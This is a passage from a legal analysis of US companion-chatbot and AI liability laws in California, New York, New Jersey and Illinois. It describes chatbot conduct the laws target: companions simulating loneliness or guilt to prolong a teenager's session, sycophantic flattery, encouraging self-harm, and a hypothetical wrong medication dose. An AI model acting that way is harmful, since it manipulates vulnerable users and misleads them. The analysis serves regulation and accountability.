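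SB 1119's rule on sexual content is broader than SB 243's because it covers written exchanges as well as images. It may also be narrower, because it uses the criminal law's demanding definition of "obscene matter", which some explicit material may not meet. The ban on romantic interest will cover some of the material that the obscenity rule does not.

The crisis rules for children are also more specific than SB 243's. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, or do both. Notifying the parent is not an option if it would put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat, but the act allows operators to provide the crisis line instead.

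If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must then keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records could matter a great deal to families in lawsuits like those against OpenAI, where the conversations are central evidence.

### Risk assessments and the definition of harm

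Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use, it must assess the risks to them. SB 1119 defines four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- psychological or emotional harm that is severe and reasonably foreseeable in a "reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights protected by state or federal law;
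- discrimination that violates state or federal law.

Suicide and self-harm count as physical harm, so they need only be reasonably foreseeable. The threshold for psychological harm is higher. An operator could argue that a child with an existing mental illness suffered in a way that a reasonable child would not have, and such children may be the most at risk from a chatbot.

In the assessment, the operator must summarise its findings on each harm, describe its methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found, and document those steps.

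The operator does not have to publish the assessment or file it with the state. Parents will see a child safety policy, which describes the protections only at a high level. The act also does not set a level of remaining risk at which a chatbot must stay off the market. A chatbot already on the market when the duty begins does not need an assessment until its next substantial modification, but few current products are likely to go long without such a modification.

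### Independent audits

According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, SB 1119 is the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators both to assess risks to children and to submit to independent child safety audits. The audit checks whether an operator has the controls and procedures it needs to comply with the act. It has four main steps:

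1. The operator gives the auditor access to all the documents that the audit reasonably requires. It may restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets, security or privacy.
2. The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies that meet each requirement. The report also covers the operator's measures against harm, the tests of whether they work, and any material departure from the act.
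3. Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator sends a summary to the attorney general. A responsible officer must attest that it is accurate.
4. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator posts a high-level summary on its website.

The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, and it remains confidential. The operator arranges the audit and provides the public with only a summary. This is more disclosure than SB 243 requires, but much less than the public report that legislators dropped would have provided.

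The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AB 1405 became law, so the second version will apply as long as AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. The first version has its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second omits both, presumably because AB 1405 sets standards for auditors.

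The audits will also cover fewer companies than news reports suggest. The requirement applies to operators, and until 2032 it exempts any operator with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, writes instead that California requires chatbot developers to submit to an independent audit. OpenAI and Google are well above the $500 million threshold, but a small company that sells only a companion app could operate for years without an audit, even though SB 243 was written to regulate that kind of product.

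### Dates and a six-month gap

SB 1119 takes effect in stages:

- **1 January 2027:** the act takes effect, including the age checks and the repeal of SB 243's duties towards known minors.
- **1 July 2027:** the risk assessments, default settings, behaviour rules and crisis rules for children begin.
- **1 January 2028:** operators must have tested their safety controls with children and parents, and the attorney general must have set up a system for complaints.
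- **1 January 2029:** large operators must have completed their first audit. A chatbot that first becomes available after this date needs an audit before release. Further audits follow every two years, and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children.
- **1 January 2032:** the exemption for smaller operators ends.

SB 1119 repeals some of SB 243's duties six months before most of the new ones begin. From January to June 2027, neither law will require break reminders for minors or specifically limit sexual content for them. SB 243's general crisis protocol, suitability warning, and disclosure duty for chatbots that could pass as human will continue to apply.

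The gap looks like a drafting mistake. TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained about overlap between SB 1119 and SB 243, and legislators may have removed the overlap without matching the dates. Operators that already send break reminders have little reason to stop for six months. Tobey and colleagues also report that another law, signed the same day as SB 1119, amends SB 243. That law could cover some of the missing duties. If it does not, the legislature could pass an urgency bill to keep the old duties in force until July.

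## What New York requires of companion chatbot operators

New York has two laws on companion chatbots, and from January 2027 an operator may have to comply with both. The New York companion law requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to regularly notify users of all ages that the chatbot is not human, with the same rules for adults and children. S9051B bans twelve categories of features for users under 18 but, unlike California's SB 1119, does not require operators to assess risks or submit to audits.

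### The crisis protocol and the notice

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) prohibits operators from providing an AI companion unless it contains a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol must detect when a user expresses either one and refer that user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline or a crisis text line.

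The law requires reasonable efforts, which means an operator does not break it every time its chatbot misses a veiled remark. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines self-harm to include self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so a user who writes about cutting but not about dying should also get the referral.

The operator must also tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though this is only required once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Someone who talks to a companion for seven hours without stopping would get three notices, but someone who spreads the same seven hours over fourteen chats in a day might get only one.

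New York operators must give every user both the opening notice and the three-hour reminder. California's SB 243 requires disclosure only under certain conditions and the reminder only for known minors. New York therefore better protects adults who have come to believe that a companion chatbot is a real person.

In other respects, California's SB 243 requires more. Its crisis protocol also has to address what the chatbot says about suicide, while New York's deals with what the user says. New York's law does not require operators to publish their protocols or report their crisis referrals, so outsiders have little information for checking compliance. It also does not regulate sexual content or require break reminders for children.

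### S9051B and Assembly bill A10379

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B as Chapter 368 of the Laws of 2026. News reports from June refer to the same measure by its Assembly number, A10379. New York legislators usually introduce matching bills in both chambers. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09051* (2026) lists A10379 as the "Same As" bill, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* pairs the signed act with A10379C, the last Assembly version. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 4 June, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and the Assembly voted the next day.

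An earlier version of the act, A10379B (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), would have taken effect 180 days after signing, in late April 2027, and would have banned outputs that promote "substantial physical harm to others". Legislators dropped those words, so the signed act does not expressly cover a chatbot that urges a child to attack a classmate.

The signed act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after Hochul signed it, and Levy gives the same date in an Associated Press report. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, but the act's text supports January. The date could still change, because Hochul also issued an approval memo, which New York governors sometimes use to record amendments agreed with legislators.

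### The twelve banned categories

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls the banned items "unsafe AI companion features" and lists them without headings, but they fall into four groups. A chatbot may not do any of the following with a user under 18.

Harmful outputs:

- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol;
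- encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid getting help from professionals or suitable adults;
- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Simulated emotions and relationships:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
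- present outputs as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them;
- raise the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- deceive minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings;
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation.

Flattery and engagement:

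- flatter the user or behave sycophantically, for instance by agreeing with whatever the user says;
- pursue engagement at the expense of its own safety guardrails.

Earlier confidences:

- use information about the user's health, well-being or personal life that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

The rule on sexual content applies to written descriptions, which SB 243's rule may not cover. The category for further features will be empty until Attorney General Letitia James issues regulations.

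The act bans design features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether one unexpected output could make an operator liable. An operator could argue that a single unexpected reply is not a design feature. SB 1119 largely avoids this dispute because it requires operators to take reasonable measures against bad behaviour, which they can document.

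The list comes close to banning companion chatbots for minors. A system counts as an AI companion under the 2025 law only if it asks unprompted emotional questions, and S9051B forbids those questions. A chatbot that doesn't ask them would arguably not be a companion under the 2025 law.

If the operator offers the stripped-down version as a separate product for teenagers, the 2025 companion law's crisis protocol may no longer apply to it. S9051B has no crisis protocol of its own. It forbids a chatbot from encouraging suicide but does not require it to refer a suicidal child to a hotline. The legislature could close this gap by extending the companion law's protocol to every chatbot that S9051B covers.

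### Example: a companion that says it will be lonely

Suppose a 15-year-old in Albany has spent an hour telling a companion app about a quarrel with her best friend. When she types that she is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her and asks her to stay a little longer.

The New York companion law allows that answer. If this was her first conversation of the day, the operator had to tell her at the start that she was not talking to a human, and the next notice is due in two hours. The crisis protocol does not apply because she has not mentioned suicide or self-harm. If she had written that she did not want to wake up tomorrow, the companion should have referred her to a crisis service.

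S9051B forbids the answer on at least three grounds, though it would have allowed a simple "good night". Saying it will be lonely suggests the companion feels human emotions. Missing her in particular implies a personal relationship, and asking her to stay is an emotional appeal. The rule on engagement probably adds a fourth ground only if the companion ignored a guardrail in the app, such as a bedtime limit.

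The next evening, the companion asks whether she has made up with her friend. S9051B probably forbids this question too, because it uses a personal matter from an earlier session. Many parents would consider the question kind, but the ban does not depend on whether the operator meant to manipulate her.

### How operators must establish age

An operator may provide the restricted features only if it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one. An operator that has never checked a user's age does not meet the second requirement, so a 15-year-old has the same protection whether or not the operator knows her age.

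But if she passes the check with her older sister's identity card, the operator has used a permitted method and does not know her real age, so it could apparently offer her the lonely companion. If it later learned that she was 15, it would have to withdraw the restricted features. As with SB 243, it is unclear whether an operator "knows" something that a user has told only the chatbot.

The permitted methods will come from regulations under the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds, and from any further rules under S9051B. Until such rules are in effect, S9051B sets its own requirements:

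- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little of the user's information as is reasonable.
- The operator may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor.
- The operator must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.
- The operator must delete the information immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires it to keep it, and may not use it for anything else.

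Yanes (2026) writes in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that companies must verify users' ages from 1 January. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) is more precise, saying that companies can either remove the features for New York users or establish who is an adult. An operator that gives everyone the restricted version seems not to need an age check.

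Adults will therefore have to go through an age check or use a chatbot that does not retain the worries they shared in earlier conversations. A small operator may well prefer to offer only the restricted version, because it avoids the cost of the checks and the risk of handling identity documents.

### The sponsors' reasons

Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026). The sponsor's memo, which Brinsa summarises, raises the concern that chatbots simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, exploiting a child's attachment and using guilt to prolong the conversation. The lonely companion chatbot in Albany behaves this way, and repeated notices that it is a machine would not stop it.

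Bernstein, a legal scholar quoted in ABA Journal, similarly says that companions flatter users, agree with them and express needs, and that they can draw people away from real relationships. On this view, flattery belongs on the list with simulated need because both keep a user in the conversation.

Hochul emphasized suicide more. According to LaCasse, Hochul read at the signing from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had confided in a chatbot. She also said that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health. That overstates the act, which restricts the use of such information but does not prohibit storing it.

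Supporters also point to how many teenagers use these products. Yanes cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The same article cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A harmful design could therefore affect many children, but these figures do not measure how often such designs cause harm or indicate which of the twelve categories matters most.

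### Objections from technology and business groups

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected to the age limit. CCIA (2026) contrasted a 16-year-old researching a school project with a 7-year-old playing video games, and proposed protecting only children under 13, as federal privacy law does. But that limit would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16. CCIA would have had a better case for different rules at different ages, which California adopted for chatbot memory.

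The Business Council of New York State wanted the legislature to wait because the companion law had been in force for less than six months and companies were still adapting to it. By January it will have been in force for almost 14 months. Waiting would have shown whether crisis protocols and notices work, but not whether a ban on flattery or emotional appeals is necessary, because the companion law does not limit them.

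The council also warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, Bloomberg Government reported in June. Tech:NYC made the same point about tutoring and homework tools. Supporters can reply that S9051B restricts how a chatbot behaves and leaves nearly all school subjects alone, so a chatbot could still explain fractions without claiming to have feelings.

That reply is only partly convincing. A chatbot that presents itself as a child's tutor may imply a professional relationship or a position of authority. Useful feedback such as "I think your second paragraph is stronger" is also worded as a personal opinion. A company can rewrite the sentence as "the second paragraph gives more evidence", but it would have to make a language model do this reliably across millions of conversations. Some companies may exclude minors instead, especially as the attorney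 general can seek a penalty for each violation.

Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, called the bill's definitions vague and subjective. Similar criticism also comes from outside industry. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Her organisation's example, which Brinsa repeats, is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be flattery, or what a frightened child needs to hear before talking to an adult. The attorney general may clarify such cases by regulation but need not, and Bot Mutiny had found no regulations by 30 October.

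The memory rule has the most serious flaw. In another of the forum's examples, described by Brinsa, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. The same problem could arise with suicide. If a boy tells a companion on Monday that he has thought about killing himself and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet, Monday's conversation is the reason to worry about Tuesday's question. But the chatbot might be barred from using it, because it is information about his mental health from an earlier session.

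S9051B has no safety exception for such cases. An operator could point out that the act does not supersede the companion law, and argue that reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation must include remembering it. A court might accept that argument, but an operator shouldn't have to rely on it when a child may be in danger. The attorney general or the legislature should add an exception for using earlier disclosures to protect the child.

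### Personal opinions and free speech

Tech:NYC says that the act's vague language raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. The ban on personal opinions is the easiest provision to challenge on those grounds. If a 17-year-old asks a chatbot for its view on whether the voting age should be 16, the chatbot may set out the arguments, but it may not answer "I think it should".

Companies can argue that the state is deciding which answers a teenager may read. Children have free speech rights, and the US Supreme Court relied partly on those rights in 2011 when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Adults could object to the age check on similar grounds.

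New York would probably argue that the act restricts how a chatbot presents ideas, not the ideas themselves. It covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so a chatbot can still give a student every argument for lowering the voting age. The state could add that a chatbot that claims to have opinions as a person does encourages children to trust it as they would a person. This defence is strong when a companion says it believes in a child and tells the child that no one else does, but weaker when a student who knows the chatbot is a machine wants to know which argument it rates higher.

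According to Bot Mutiny, the governor's announcement mentioned the ban on encouraging self-harm but not the bans on opinions and flattery, which are harder to defend in court than that one. If a court struck down the ban on opinions, the act's severability clause would keep the other eleven categories in force.

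## Liability for injuries under A5607

The companion chatbot laws of California and New York mostly regulate how operators run their chatbots, while A5607 would also regulate who pays when a chatbot injures someone. The bill's official statement describes the liability rules in one sentence, which does not mention defects. Much of the bill's effect depends on whether an injured user would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective.

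### Three rules on injuries

A5607 combines three rules:

- The product rule: a chatbot counts as a product in a product liability action.
- The duty: a chatbot provider must ensure that the use of its chatbot does not injure a user.
- Liability without fault: a provider can be liable even if it took all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot, or did not distribute it to the user directly.

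The official statement that Pizarro reproduces includes the product rule and the duty. Giella reports the no-fault liability rule, and The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* also describes the bill as imposing strict liability.

Each rule would take away an argument companies could make against liability. Companies usually describe chatbots as services, and strict product liability generally does not apply to services. The product rule would end that argument in New Jersey by treating chatbots as products. The duty would prevent a provider from arguing that it owed the user no duty. Under the rule on liability without fault, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested carefully.

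A5607's duty protects only users. EPIC told legislators that chatbots can contribute to violence against other people, but the victims have usually never used the chatbot. In Florida, a widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A plaintiff in her position could not rely on the duty, but she could still try the product rule, because New Jersey product liability law also protects foreseeable bystanders.

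### What a plaintiff must prove today

The New Jersey Products Liability Act, which the legislature passed in 1987, governs injury claims about products. A manufacturer or seller is liable only if the plaintiff proves that the product was probably "not reasonably fit, suitable or safe" for its intended purpose. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a court's summary of the three permitted grounds:

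- Manufacturing defect: the product departed from the maker's specifications or performance standards, or from otherwise identical units.
- Warning defect: it lacked adequate warnings or instructions.
- Design defect: its design was defective.

The plaintiff must also prove that the defect caused harm. Harm under the Act includes death, illness, physical injury, emotional harm and damage to other property, but not purely financial loss. Someone who lost their savings on a chatbot's investment tip would therefore probably have no claim.

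Liability under the Act is called strict, but the company's care is irrelevant only in claims over manufacturing defects. A warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it in similar circumstances. Design claims usually depend on whether the company could have chosen a safer design.

Companies also have several defences:

- No feasible alternative: when the product left the manufacturer's control, no practical and technically feasible design would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.
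- Obvious danger: the harm came from an inherent characteristic that ordinary users would recognise.
- Unavoidable danger: nobody could have made the product safe, and it carried an adequate warning.
- Unforeseeable misuse: the plaintiff used the product for a purpose or in a manner that the company could not have foreseen.
- Innocent seller: a seller that did not make the product can avoid strict liability by identifying the manufacturer.

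The defence of obvious danger is especially useful to chatbot companies, since they can argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. *Product Liability and Safety* (Silver, Cotton and colleagues, 2026), a legal guide, calls it a potent tool for manufacturers. The defence of misuse will probably help them less, because New Jersey courts often take a very expansive view of what misuse a manufacturer should foresee, according to CLM's *New Jersey Product Liability Resources*. For example, a company that offers a chatbot for any question would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee questions about medicine.

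A seller loses the innocent seller defence if it controlled the relevant part of the design, if it knew or should have known of the defect, or if the plaintiff has no practical way to recover from the manufacturer. Norris McLaughlin's *Amazon Can Have Products Liability as a “Product Seller”* describes a 2022 federal decision that Amazon was a product seller under the Act and could not avoid strict liability. An app store that distributes another company's chatbot would face a similar dispute if the chatbot were a product.

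A plaintiff may have difficulty proving a defect when even the developer cannot explain a chatbot's answer. In a case over a chainsaw battery that allegedly caught fire while charging, a federal judge dismissed the plaintiff's claims, some permanently, according to White and Williams' *Federal Court Sets High Bar for Pleading Products Liability Cases*. But a plaintiff does not always have to identify the exact flaw, because circumstantial evidence can be enough, according to a federal appeals ruling reported in Products Liability Law Reporter's *New Jersey law does not preclude circumstantial evidence test* (2020).

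Silver and colleagues report that New Jersey courts treat the Act as the only route for personal injury claims about products, and reject attempts to plead the same claim as negligence. The product rule could therefore take away a claim that users have now. They can currently sue a chatbot company for negligence because it is unsettled whether the Act applies. Once a chatbot is a product, they would have to prove a defect, unless A5607's duty creates a separate claim.

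Some fraud claims would survive, because the Third Circuit held in *Sun Chemical Corp. v. Fike Corp.* (2020) that the Act absorbs only some consumer fraud claims. The plaintiff alleged that the seller of an explosion suppression system had misrepresented it. By the same logic, a user could still sue over an advertisement that falsely promised accurate medical answers.

### Whether chatbots are already products

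The Products Liability Act does not define "product", and the most relevant New Jersey case favours chatbot companies. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that New Jersey courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. A man whom a court had released days earlier allegedly murdered her son. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Judge Krause (2020), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the formula was not a product, both because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because information and recommendations are not products.

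The decision is not binding precedent, and New Jersey's courts have final authority over state law. A judge could also distinguish a commercial chatbot from a formula that a foundation provides to courts. Still, a chatbot's answers are information and recommendations, so OpenAI or Anthropic would surely cite the case.

In a Florida case, however, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward in May 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. For example, a missing age check is part of the app's design, while a character's opinions are expression.

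The line between design and expression will be hard to draw for chatbots. A companion's declaration of love is expression, but the developer trained the companion to say such things. A plaintiff can blame almost any harmful answer on bad design, and the company can nearly always respond that the design choice was a decision about what to express.

Judge Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Nobody will decide those questions in that case, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The ruling is still useful to plaintiffs, but it does not bind New Jersey judges.

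The settlements also ended a case that could have produced an early ruling in New York. The family of a 14-year-old had sued Character Technologies in federal court there in September 2025. According to the UIC Law Library, they alleged that the app led to severe emotional distress and a near-fatal act of self-harm.

California is the main setting for suits against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025, pleading strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. George Mason University (2026) counted seven suits filed in California state courts in 2025 that blamed OpenAI for users' suicides. More followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July a man with bipolar disorder sued over answers that allegedly encouraged his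 manic thinking (Carroll 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*).

These plaintiffs did not need a law like A5607 to file their claims, but they must either persuade judges that ChatGPT is a product or prove negligence. A5607 would spare New Jersey plaintiffs the preliminary dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, which can take years if a company appeals.

### Two readings of A5607

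The product rule is fairly clear, but the duty and the rule on liability without fault can be read in two ways. An injured user would have to prove either that the chatbot was defective, as with any other product, or only that using it caused the injury, depending on the reading.

Several things favour the defect reading. Under the Products Liability Act, a company is liable in a product liability action "only if" the plaintiff proves a defect, and A5607 would make a chatbot a product for such actions. The bill's supporters also compare chatbots to defective goods, as in the introduction to the model bill, published by Fairplay, which calls airbags that fail to deploy "faulty". The introduction adds that the model complements existing product liability law, which suggests that it is not meant to replace the requirement to prove a defect.

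The wording that Giella reports also resembles section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American tort law. Section 402A makes sellers liable even if they took all possible care and had no contract with the user, but only if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The model bill's drafters may have borrowed this wording and assumed that the limit to defective products would still apply.

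A plaintiff's lawyer would argue that the drafters borrowed from product liability law but left out its requirement of a defect. The model legislation makes a provider liable for "any injury" it caused a user through the use of its chatbot, and neither its liability section nor the official statement on A5607 contains the word "defect." A duty to "ensure" that no injury occurs is much more demanding than a duty to sell a product free of defects.

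Legislators can require proof of a defect when they want to. For example, the AI LEAD Act, a federal proposal by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products but base claims on grounds such as defective design and failure to warn, according to UIC Law Library. Courts also try to give every part of a statute some effect. If A5607 makes a chatbot a product and the user must still prove a defect, it is not obvious what the bill's separate duty adds.

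The rule on liability without fault could make a modest difference by stopping providers from relying on their own reasonable conduct, which still matters in warning and design claims. A user would then have to prove that a warning was inadequate, but not that a prudent company would have written a better one. This intermediate reading keeps the defect requirement and gives A5607's other rules some effect.

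Reading A5607 to cover any injury that a chatbot contributes to would produce strange results. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the user follows the instructions and cuts a finger. Using the chatbot arguably contributed to the injury, but the knife's maker would not be liable unless the knife was defective, and it is hard to see why the chatbot's provider should be liable without a defect either. Courts could avoid this result by applying a strict causation test, but they would then in effect require a defect.

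The defect reading is therefore more likely to prevail, because courts usually expect clear wording before they drop a basic element of a claim. That outcome isn't certain, because judges often prefer a later, specific statute to an older, general one. The Appropriations Committee could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence on whether the plaintiff must prove a defect under the Products Liability Act. It should also state whether the Act's defences apply. The model bill preserves existing defences, but the official statement does not mention a similar clause in A5607. Without one, it is unclear whether an app store could still use the innocent seller defence.

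### Example: a wrong dose of methotrexate

Suppose a 60-year-old man in Trenton takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with this condition normally take it weekly, and taking it daily can be fatal. He asks a general-purpose chatbot how often to take his tablets and gets the answer "daily". A week later he is in hospital with damaged bone marrow.

Before releasing the chatbot, the developer had pharmacists check thousands of its answers about medicines and corrected every error they found. A line under the chat window warns that the chatbot can make mistakes.

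These facts are hypothetical, but similar claims have reached the courts. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California state court in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice caused him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

**Negligence.** The man in Trenton could argue that a careful company would have made the chatbot check every dose against the official drug label. The developer would produce its test records and would probably win. The developer could also argue that he was partly to blame if the pharmacy's label gave the weekly dose.

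**Existing product liability law.** He would first have to persuade a judge that the chatbot is a product. The *Rodgers* decision is against him, and the distinction in *Garcia* doesn't help much, because he is complaining about what the chatbot told him. His best argument would be that the missing label check is a design defect. Chatbots can already look up documents while they answer, and checking doses would not make them worse at other tasks, so the developer would have trouble showing that no feasible alternative existed.

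He could also argue, more boldly, that the answer was a manufacturing defect. The Act counts a departure from the developer's own performance standards as such a defect, and the answer departed from them if they required correct doses. Careful testing would then be no defence. The developer would reply that every user gets the same model, so no unit was faulty.

A user who reads the warning under the chat window learns that the chatbot can make mistakes, but not that a confident answer about a dangerous medicine may be wrong. A jury could therefore find the warning inadequate.

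Under A5607, the man would no longer have to argue over whether the chatbot is a product. If the bill is read to require a defect, he would still need to prove the missing label check or another defect, and that it caused his illness. If it is read to cover any injury, he would need to prove only that following the answer made him ill, and the hospital records and chat log would probably be enough to do that.

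If he lived in Sacramento instead, California's SB 243 would probably cover the chatbot, but none of its duties requires accurate medical answers, so he would have no violation to sue over. He could still bring negligence and product claims under the state's general law, which SB 243 leaves in place. Another California law, AB 316, would bar the developer from arguing in its defense that the AI had acted autonomously.

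If he lived in Buffalo, he could not sue under New York's companion law, which has no rule on medical answers and probably does not cover general-purpose chatbots. S9051B would not help an adult either. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate comes closer, because it would stop certain businesses from disclaiming liability when their chatbots give materially incorrect information that causes demonstrable harm. But a business could avoid liability by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within 30 days of notice, which would be of little use to someone whose bone marrow had already failed.

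| Source of the claim | What the man would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused his illness | He probably loses |
| New Jersey Products Liability Act today | The chatbot is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused his illness | Uncertain |
| A5607, defect reading | The chatbot was defective, and the defect caused his illness | Better chance than today |
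| A5607, any-injury reading | Using the chatbot caused his illness | He probably wins |
| SB 243 | The operator broke one of its duties and injured him | No claim, because there was no breach |
| New York companion law | Not applicable, because users cannot sue under it | No claim |

A5607 goes further than the companion laws here, because neither of them deals with a dangerous answer to an ordinary question. It departs less from existing tort law. The clause about providers that never dealt with the user resembles a rule New Jersey has had since 1960, when its Supreme Court stopped requiring a direct contract in claims over unsafe products, in a case about a car with faulty steering. For the man in Trenton, the product rule would be the main certain gain. Abolishing the defect requirement would be a much larger change, but it is the part of the bill least certain to happen.

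### The dispute over Illinois's HB5044

Illinois legislators have already argued over nearly the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), or HB5044, consists almost entirely of the product rule, the duty and liability without fault. It would deem chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions". This phrase supports the reading that liability requires a defect, since other product liability actions require one.

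Illinois House Democrats quote the Illinois bill's sponsor, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, as wanting "exactly the same standard we apply to any other dangerous product", which suggests that a user would have to prove a defect. David Warnick, an Illinois lawyer, stresses a different part of the bill, writing in *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) that a provider's care would become irrelevant once a chatbot was a product. The two statements are compatible, because a provider's care can be irrelevant even if the user must prove a defect.

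NetChoice assumed that the bill would make providers liable for any injury. It told legislators that the bill would impose "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms", and that a provider might have to pay even if a user misused the chatbot or ignored its warnings. It also argued that AI systems differ from brake pads, which stay the same after manufacture and fail predictably, because developers keep updating AI systems and the results depend on what users type.

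NetChoice also listed pharmaceuticals among the products with predictable harms, which weakens its comparison with brake pads, because the same pill can cure one patient and injure another. Courts have applied product liability to medicines for decades, with special rules on warnings. Updates do create a problem of proof, since a plaintiff may have to reconstruct the version of a chatbot that gave an answer months earlier. The developer is usually better placed than the user to keep a record of that version.

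NetChoice's objection on misuse is stronger, because HB5044 lacks the model bill's clause preserving existing defences. A court would probably still consider misuse when deciding causation, but legislators could easily have copied the clause. NetChoice also warned that the definition of a chatbot might cover search results, playlist descriptions and spoken directions from a navigation app. This is far-fetched for playlist descriptions, which hardly simulate a conversation, but less so for search engines that answer questions in full sentences.

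In her testimony for EPIC, Kara Williams called the bill an important step towards "justice for people who have suffered severe harm". Her statement responds to NetChoice's claim that negligence law is enough. An injured user usually cannot see a company's test results before suing, and may never be able to show which precaution the company should have taken. EPIC's public summary does not address the objections about misuse and causation.

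The Illinois attorney general's office also supported the bill. The Center Square reports that Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney general, said the office had reviewed cases of harm from false information that chatbots gave. Zach Kahn of the American Innovators Network warned that broad strict liability would disproportionately hurt small companies. Representative Daniel Didech replied that every car manufacturer, large or small, has to install seat belts.

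Didech's seat belt comparison supports a law that specifies in advance what a company must do, rather than strict liability. Under a seat belt rule, even a small manufacturer knows when it has complied. Under strict liability, a company must work out the precautions itself and pay if they fail. Kahn accepted core safety rules and objected to the liability standard, so he and Didech may have disagreed less than it seemed.

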